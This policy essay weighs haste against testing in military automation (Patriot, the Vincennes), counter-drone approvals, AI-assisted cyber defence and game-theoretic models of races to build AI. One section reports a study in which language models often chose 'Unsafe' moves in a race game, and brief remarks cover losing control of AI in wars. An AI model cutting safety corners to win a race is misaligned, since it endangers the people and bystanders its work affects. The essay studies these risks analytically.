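In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot operators alert in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. An operator who has had little to do must also work out the whole situation again before stepping in, which can take longer than the engagement lasts.

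Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone sits at the console. Officers who approve targets proposed by software can defer to it in a similar way. Hawley would keep the automation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every shot. Hawley's preferred remedy is long practice on difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it.

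The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reported that crews still shot down friendly aircraft too often in 2006 trials of new Patriot software, and the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. Hawley had warned of such problems years earlier and might be inclined to see that warning confirmed, but the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and for training that included surprises.

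*Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to a development process in which developers consulted operators only when the design was nearly complete. Contractors left operators to handle whatever the software could not, and nobody checked until the end whether operators could do so. If that is right, better training can fix only part of the problem.

### When the machine's data were right

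Giving the decision back to people, as the Patriot cases might suggest, would not rule out fatal mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the decision themselves and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that could automate everything from tracking to firing. Aegis was in the Gulf because warning times were short. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles could reach shipping in "a matter of seconds" and that Aegis was the best defence against them.

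Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings. An operator briefly received an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the equipment's search range did not follow the airliner unless the operator moved it by hand. The crew sent several radio warnings but received no answer.

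Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off. Then an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was in fact climbing, and Aegis was showing its altitude correctly. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without looking at the display directly in front of them. Rogers, who was still directing the gun battle, had less than a minute left to decide. The airliner was at 13,500 feet and inside its assigned corridor when the missiles hit it.

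Medical officers who examined the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that they are under attack reject information that does not fit. *Machine Failing* emphasizes the displays more. An engineer had asked in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare successive altitude readings during combat. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number automatically and left the old number attached to an American aircraft that was landing elsewhere. That would explain why several people reported a descent.

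Human control did not stop the *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner, even though correct data was available. Aegis alone might not have done better, because it could not identify types of aircraft, and an automatic rule to fire at any approaching aircraft that did not answer and had no confirmed identity might have destroyed the same airliner. In the Tornado case the crew accepted a wrong classification, and the *Vincennes* crew overlooked a correct reading. Neither crew had the time or independent information to check the machine effectively.

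After the attack on the *Stark*, the US military also revised its rules to make clear that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The change was meant to address the danger of waiting too long, but a year later a captain fired too soon. Loosening the rules after defenders miss an attack can be reasonable, but it puts more harmless aircraft at risk, and the decision has to account for that risk too.

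### Safeguards for a system that must stay on

Air-defence crews who cannot turn a system off for long can still limit what it does. The cases show how several of these limits worked under pressure.

A force can choose an *operating mode*, but Patriot had only two, and the automatic one gave operators few chances to intervene. The standby order of 2003 was meant to create a third option by combining two separate settings, so safety depended on an officer remembering both. An order to get ready then became, in effect, an order to fire. A mode that kept the fast reaction to missiles but required a separate firing command, clearly shown on the display, might have prevented the second shootdown.

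Restricting the *target class* failed for another reason. The physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that Patriot never had a reason to fire at an aircraft, because Iraq's air force was grounded. Its crews already had no role against aircraft, but that restriction depended on the label on the display, which was wrong. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and called for narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons. Narrower criteria could exclude an enemy missile that intelligence has missed.

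*Restricted zones* can protect aircraft without requiring the weapon to recognise them. The Tornado followed the published rules for its return, but those rules had been written without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. On the *Vincennes*, the airliner's corridor gave little protection because it was one piece of evidence among many. Air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, and an attacker could fly along one. A corridor in which the weapon cannot fire is a much stronger safeguard, but it is practical only where the force can accept that gap in its defences or cover it by other means.

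The *power to switch off* worked best, in the sense that Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft after the Air Force took away its authority to fire, but this also removed most of the protection Patriot provided. Operators could also abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board thought the officer at headquarters should have done so to save White. Hawley calls that hindsight. An officer who believes a missile is coming has little reason to abort the interceptor.

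*Training* failed in 2003 because it taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on recognising false alarms. A well-rehearsed crew could therefore do worse than a hesitant one when the classification was wrong. Training can also be the slowest of these safeguards to repair, since a commander can change a firing rule overnight but cannot produce experienced operators in a week.

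### Counter-drone approvals in 2026

Small drones are often difficult to defend against more because of their number than their speed. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and appears on radar 3 kilometres away takes 100 seconds to arrive, longer than the slower missile above. An officer who needs 10 seconds for each approval can approve firing on at most ten drones in that time, so an attack by thirty would require more officers or automatic firing.

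The Pentagon has made it harder for officials to refuse or delay defences against drones. Under a memorandum of 2 October 2026, they must treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). They may give interim or conditional approval when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. They must explain any denial in writing, and if they do not act within 30 days, the case goes to the office of the Secretary of Defense. A corrected version, dated 5 November, requires them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

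A written estimate of the harm that waiting might cause is useful, because officials can otherwise treat delay as harmless. A drone's arrival within seconds is a reason to automate the shot, but to justify shortening an approval that takes months, the Pentagon needs evidence of how much harm to expect during those months. The memorandum responds to a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some of them reportedly in coordinated swarms. Observers fear that the drones are spying, which is serious, but the harm from spying is harder to estimate than the losses from a missile attack, and the threat may leave more time for tests.

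The October memorandum still calls for testing, and some of its changes only remove duplication. The military services will not repeat a weapon's safety review while its setup and use stay the same, unless a significant change brings a new risk. Patriot shows why it matters what officials count as a change. The Army took logic from a nuclear missile defence and used it in crowded skies, where the same automation became far more dangerous. Airliners, private aircraft and people on the ground may also be near American bases. Federal agencies agreed in November to counter drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). To keep to that agreement, reviewers would have to treat a move from an empty test range to a base near an airport as a new use, even if the equipment is unchanged.

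## Cyber defence: when attackers already use AI

Network defenders usually have more time than a ship's crew, often days instead of seconds, but they are even less able to avoid the contest. Attackers choose when to strike and need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every connected machine at all hours. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the field "inherently asymmetric and adversarial".

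Once a fix is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version of the software with the new one. If an organisation takes I days to install the update and attackers need A days to build a working attack, the organisation is exposed for I − A days, or not at all if A is larger.

AI can greatly shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. If an organisation installs fixes after 14 days and attackers need 10, it is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, it is exposed for 13. Faster attacks also make it riskier to delay a fix for testing. An organisation that can install a fix in five days can spend five more days testing it at no extra risk if attackers need ten. If attackers need only one, each day of testing adds a day of exposure. Exposure can last even longer than these figures suggest, because some attackers find a flaw before any fix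 exists.

### Which mistakes defenders can undo

AI can help with four different tasks in cyber defence, and its mistakes are much easier to reverse in some than in others.

| Task | A mistaken AI action | Can defenders undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Reports a flaw that is not there | Yes, at the price of a reviewer's time |
| Writing fixes | Writes a fix that is incomplete or breaks something | Easily before release; afterwards only with a second update |
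| Installing fixes | Installs an update that disables machines | Usually, unless the machines no longer start |
| Responding to intrusions | Disconnects a healthy server or blocks a real user | Access returns quickly, but the harm done meanwhile may be permanent |

In the last task, failing to act can be just as irreversible, since stolen data can't be made secret again. The case for letting AI act alone is strongest here, but a false alarm can also do the most harm, for example by cutting a hospital off from its records. Finding flaws and writing fixes give a person time to check the result, and most of the public evidence for AI defence concerns those two tasks.

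### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, asking teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the scoring rewarded finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams entered the semifinal and seven reached the final in August 2025, where DARPA gave them 54 million lines of code and four hours of cloud computing each.

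DARPA had planted 70 flaws in the code. Together, the seven systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The agency's announcement gives higher rates, 86% and 68%, which match the same counts divided by 63, the number of challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. These rates combine the results of all seven systems, so an organisation that used only one should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

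DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, far below many of the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws. At that rate, the $359,000 the teams spent on computing and AI models implies more than 2,000 successes. Only 70 flaws were planted, so that total must include many teams solving the same problem. Dividing the spending by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, which is still cheap for a serious one.

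The systems also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. They produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java but for none of the six in C, an older language that underlies much of the internet's basic software. Success with planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how well the systems can repair the real ones that matter most. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 flaws in more than 30 software projects in a follow-up that ended in March 2026. It also reports that DARPA tracked how they worked with the code's maintainers, who have to accept a fix before anyone benefits from it.

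### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language written in C, runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found, one of its developers noticed signs of a deeper flaw in how PHP handles memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody could find a way to exploit it at the time. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a "structural failure".

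In 2026, audits that used AI showed how serious the flaw was. The security firm Calif began its audit on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The contrast with 2024 suggests how much AI can speed up this work, but the comparison is imperfect because Calif was looking for attacks, while PHP's developers had more concrete problems to fix.

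The foundation made the repair its top priority, and its staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The fix reached the public on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Before then, the largest web hosts received the fix in confidence, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*.

The identifiers of two related flaws leaked online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, which the foundation describes as two days before its target date. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that PHP had publicly scheduled the release for 14:00 UTC the next day and reserved the right to publish sooner. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) blames the leaks for turning a routine update into an emergency, while Whittaker thinks the secrecy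 largely held. Both could be right if attackers learned from the leak that the flaws existed but little about how to use them.

At least one attacker already knew more. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

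#### The price of going offline

A fix was available, but operators still had to install it. InfoQ describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. The security company Wordfence warned in The Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026) that automatic updates would not help owners of sites built with WordPress, a popular publishing tool.

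Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update or else apply temporary protections, and to consider taking systems offline if they could do neither in time. By 22 October, 32 British government services were offline and four were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026), which cites Sky News. The BBC and local councils also acted to protect their services, according to McElroy's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warned of disruption and finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

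These operators faced the same kind of choice, although they were declining to run vulnerable software rather than an AI system. They shut down a service for some hours so that they had time to install the fix properly. The disruption seems to have been minor in Britain, where Downing Street said that no large public-facing service was affected. A payment network or an emergency dispatch system might not be able to shut down for that long. For everyone else, being able to close for a day weakens the claim that only automatic installation is fast enough.

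#### Whether the attack came

By the morning of 26 October, decoy servers and other sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports that attackers had taken control of a deliberately easy-to-attack decoy run by a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. No real organisation had publicly reported a successful attack. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an intrusion at a European government agency to the flaws.

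In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker attributes the quiet week to both the early fixes for large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, so it does not settle the question. The early fixes and shutdowns were justified if they prevented mass attacks, but if the flaws were simply hard to exploit, some sites closed unnecessarily. Operators could not know on 21 October which was true, and for a small website, a few hours offline did little harm compared with a possible attack. It is also unclear how much AI helped the attackers, and the strongest evidence that AI sped up an attack on PHP comes from the people who were trying to protect it.

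On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October fix had only partly repaired (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The mistake could be corrected, but every operator had to install another update.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A defender can also do great damage by moving fast. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing on restart, and staff often had to repair them one by one.

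The update contained detection settings, not an AI model. In its August 2024 root-cause analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. A new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the fault did no harm for months. The July update was the first to check that field, so Falcon tried to read a value that was not there. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, its failure crashed the whole machine.

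CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but its tests also accepted anything in the last field. The program that checked each update before release wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be present. Several safeguards therefore shared one wrong assumption, and more of the same testing would not have found it.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent detection settings to everyone at once so that Falcon could keep up with new threats. After the outage, CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and the checking program, added tests, and began sending the settings to a small group first. It also promised customers more control over when they receive them. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, the same mistake would have disabled about 85,000 machines.

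A delay of a few hours also carries a risk, because customers go without the new protection. In this case the risk would probably have been small, because CrowdStrike had sent the update to gather data on possible new attack methods, not to stop an attack that was already spreading. It had treated a whole category of updates as urgent without assessing how urgent each one was. The PHP fix was more urgent because publishing it helped attackers, and each day's delay in installing it added to the danger.

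### Early access for selected defenders

An AI company can give defenders more time by letting some of them use a strong model before attackers have anything comparable. Early in 2026, for example, the PHP project worked with Alpha-Omega, a group that supports open-source security, to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It later added OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reported flaws.

The gain is largest when the selected defender maintains software that many others use. A bank that searches its own systems protects mainly itself, while a repair to PHP protects every site that installs it, even if the site's owner has never used the model. People who run neglected or unusual software are left out, as are small operators who hear of a flaw only when everyone else does. Large hosts had the PHP fix before its release, but Whittaker notes that many other servers were still vulnerable nine days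 afterwards.

Admitting more defenders would be fairer but would make secrets harder to keep. If each organisation that knows of a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, and the chances are independent, the risk of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 39% with fifty. This is a reason to give the model to many maintainers but tell only a few organisations about each flaw.

The PHP case also gives a rough idea of how long the defenders' lead lasts. Amazon saw the first known attempt to exploit the flaw 67 days after Calif reported it, four days before the fix was public. If that attacker found the flaw independently, the defenders had a head start of at most 67 days and needed 71. If the attacker stole the details, the episode shows the danger of leaks but is weak evidence of how quickly attackers catch up.

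A better model also doesn't help much if nobody has time to deal with its findings. Between 1 July and mid-October, according to the PHP Foundation, PHP's security team published 15 flaws but also had to check over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker adds that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. Money for maintainers may therefore extend the defenders' lead more than a stronger model would.

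### Danzig's case for urgency

Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who sits on RAND's board, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (RAND, 2025) that US officials urgently need to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview, he sets aside the dispute over whether AI will favour attack or defence. Either way, he says, the first to use it gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. A state that repairs its software before others can attack it is much safer, and one that hides ways into an opponent's systems may be able to deter an attack.

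Danzig mainly criticises officials who postpone work on cyber defence because they expect a far more capable AI to change everything. He compares them to some officers who objected in the 1990s when he, as a Navy official, pressed for vaccinating some troops against anthrax. The officers cited the vaccine's drawbacks and wanted to wait for one that would work against every biological threat, an idea the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg dismissed as a fantasy. Danzig wants more AI expertise at senior levels, closer ties with AI companies and more weight for cyber defence in the Pentagon, where land, sea and air each have a service to argue for them.

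The history of the PHP flaw supports Danzig. PHP's developers saw the first signs in 2024 and could have repaired the flaw long before anyone had a working attack. They lost that time to indecision and a shortage of staff rather than excessive testing, so the lesson is to start earlier, which would also leave more time for tests. Danzig says that technology has to advance "month-to-month or year-to-year", which leaves time for a month-long trial. His argument is a weaker reason to let AI disconnect servers or install updates unsupervised, because a first mover's mistake there can spread as quickly as CrowdStrike's did.

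Unlike repairing one's own software, planting backdoors in an opponent's leaves the defender's flaws in place. It also gives an opponent who suspects it a new reason to hurry.

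## How one side's haste changes the other side's choice

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, treats this as a case of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Each side may automate mainly because it expects the other to. The loss from declining to use AI, L0, then depends partly on what both sides have already done. A military that hurries today may face a higher L0 next year because its opponent hurried in reply.

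Researchers have built simple models of such races, usually with AI companies in mind. The models help identify what makes people cut back on safety, although some of their assumptions don't fit war well.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

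A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

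s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because a team gains little by skimping when capability mostly decides the race.

Teams behave differently when all capabilities are public. The most capable team then wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because anything higher would let the second team overtake it. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1.

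| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model's most surprising result is that ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later research that disputes this, in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners.

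Enmity is likely to be high in a war. A country that expects occupation may think an enemy victory is as bad as a disaster, or even worse, though Armstrong and colleagues leave out the second case. But the disaster in their model ruins both winners and losers. An accidental nuclear exchange would do that, but most failures of military AI would not.

### When safety costs performance

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always slows a team down. Robert Trager and colleagues made the strength of that link a variable, the safety-performance trade-off, which is the amount of speed or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that after a breakthrough in safety research, a company could keep its system's performance the same and benefit from the lower risk, or raise performance until the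 risk returns to its earlier level. Cyclists who wear helmets may also take more risks, but they usually keep some of the benefit, while companies with rivals can lose all of it.

Developers who already take so much risk that more recklessness would hardly improve performance are an exception. They cannot use a safety breakthrough to go faster, so it makes them safer. Small advances in safety may therefore help least with developers who are already fairly careful. An army might face a similar choice with software that is better at telling military trucks from civilian ones. It could keep using the software in open desert and make fewer mistakes, or start using it in towns, where mistakes are more likely.

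Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager put the trade-off into a formula. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power a developer spends on safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive the safety spending is. The number θ measures how steep the trade-off is. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of no disaster, and the developer doubles performance without spending more on safety. If θ is 1, the chance falls to 82%. If θ is −0.5, it rises to 93%.

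θ can be negative when only safe systems perform well. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashes often, however fast it is. But Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager distinguish a car's engineering from its owner's decision about where to use it. Letting the same car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways makes it more useful but also more dangerous. The Army made a similar decision when it ran Patriot in automatic mode where many friendly aircraft were flying.

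When the trade-off is steep, a close contest is dangerous because neither side can take precautions without risking defeat. A subsidy that only brings a weaker developer level with a stronger one can make both less safe. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. Applied to states, this would be an argument for one state having a commanding lead.

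### The race in numbers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which one player's haste can change the other's best choice. Two players, each representing a company, choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in every round. A Safe move earns 1.0 if the rival also plays Safe and 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. An Unsafe move earns 2.4 against Safe and 2.0 against Unsafe. A player advances 1 step by playing Safe and 1.5 steps by playing Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasts nine rounds on average.

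Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and players who tie split it. Only a winner or a player who ties then risks losing everything, including the earnings from each round. The risk equals the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives one player's expected payoff over nine rounds if each player sticks to one kind of move.

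| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60%, the better choice depends on the rival. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player earns more by playing Safe (59 compared with 48.6), but against one who always plays Unsafe, a player earns only 5.4 by playing Safe, compared with 27.2 by playing Unsafe. Both players would prefer to earn 59 each, but neither can if the other plays Unsafe. Even at 90%, Unsafe is slightly better against a rival who plays Unsafe.

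Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Someone who plays Unsafe just once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. If the maximum risk is 60%, that player's risk is under 7% and the expected payoff is about 103. Restraint is therefore stable only if each player can see the other's moves and respond. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a simplified game with four strategies and found that, with a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy was to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. With a maximum of 10% or 60%, the stable strategies started Unsafe.

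### How people and language models played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play the game. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. In another model, which allowed for differences between pairs of players, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The link is plausible, since copying an unsafe rival usually benefits the player in this game, but a pattern found this way needs a new experiment to confirm it.

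The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left first moves out of the model. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. An Unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, whereas in war the victims may be bystanders.

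In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The rival's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but the gap between the players mattered more for GPT-5-nano.

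Small changes in the instructions could reverse how a model's position in the race affected its choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran a detailed check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would probably do better. Still, if a commander asked a model whether to match an opponent's haste, the answer might depend more on the choice of model and the wording of the question than on the opponent.

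### What is different in war

In the game, an Unsafe player moves faster and bears the consequences only after winning. But an unreliable weapon often endangers its own side first, as Patriot did in 2003. A drone that gets lost over its own troops is both more dangerous and less useful. For failures like these, θ is small or negative, and an army that hurries gains little advantage over its enemy.

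This is why Kempkey and colleagues, who study wars that are not between great powers, call the pressure to use less controllable AI "plausible but highly conditional". It depends on the military preference for reliable weapons, how steep the trade-off is for future frontier models, and whether the people fighting can get very capable AI. They consider the link between such wars and loss of control over AI the most speculative part of their study, and decline to quantify it.

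They describe two more ways a long war could make AI harder to control. A government may hand intelligence and coordination work to AI because it lacks capable staff. When many AI systems and people interact in combat, it may also be harder to notice a fault or trace its source. The second problem could be smaller than they fear, since AI can also improve monitoring.

Small wars may also put pressure on countries that are not fighting. Kempkey and colleagues think such wars are likely to accelerate military competition in AI, because other countries see what works. When an army fields an AI system in desperation, governments that have time to test may therefore find it harder to decline to use one. There are many opportunities for this, since a conflict database the paper cites recorded 61 wars involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

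A military's self-interest is an imperfect safeguard even when its own soldiers bear the risk. Armed forces accept accidents as part of their work. Scharre notes that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. The programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No enemy set that deadline, so a military can cut corners and endanger its own soldiers even without pressure from an adversary.

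An army has even less self-interested reason to protect outsiders. If its software mistakes civilians for fighters, the army may gain speed and suffer little from the errors. The race models therefore apply best to harm that falls on civilians or that both sides would share, such as accidental escalation. They are less useful for predicting whether an army will buy weapons that do not work.

### A race without an arms race

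Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. In an arms race, by the definition Scharre uses, two comparable rivals each respond to the other by raising military spending more than 10% a year, instead of the usual 4% or 5%. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. That figure is six years old and small budgets can grow quickly, so it does not show whether the term fits today.

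Scharre warns that officials who believe they are in a race may skip tests to field a system first, whether or not budget figures show an arms race. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent this, because it can still be reckless at some stages. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre advises governments not to talk of an AI arms race, since such talk gives other states a reason to hurry.

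Danzig now urges the United States to move faster in cyber defence. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking military superiority but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security", because military strength can deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also soon spreads to other countries, so the more the United States innovates, the more such technology it will eventually face from abroad. Other countries' safety standards may be lower, and an AI system or a pathogen that they release by accident could harm Americans too.

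In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, a large enough lead brings safety because the other developers nearly drop out. Danzig expects other countries to acquire the technology anyway, which is a serious objection to the idea that a commanding lead brings safety. A lead may still give the leader time for testing, but it does nothing about systems the leader does not control.

Danzig also thinks that keeping a person in charge of each decision has a small and shrinking benefit. By the time a decision reaches that person, it is probably too late to prevent the harm, according to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018). Danzig would build safeguards into the machine from the start, as engineers do with nuclear weapons. He also thinks the United States should plan for accidents and work with its opponents on ways to report them, shared controls and treaties.

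### What could make it safe to wait

In the game with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who trusted each other to stay safe would earn 59 each instead of 27.2. One player cannot create that trust alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar problem among AI companies. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months. If one lab slows down without such a rule, the others slow down only partly.

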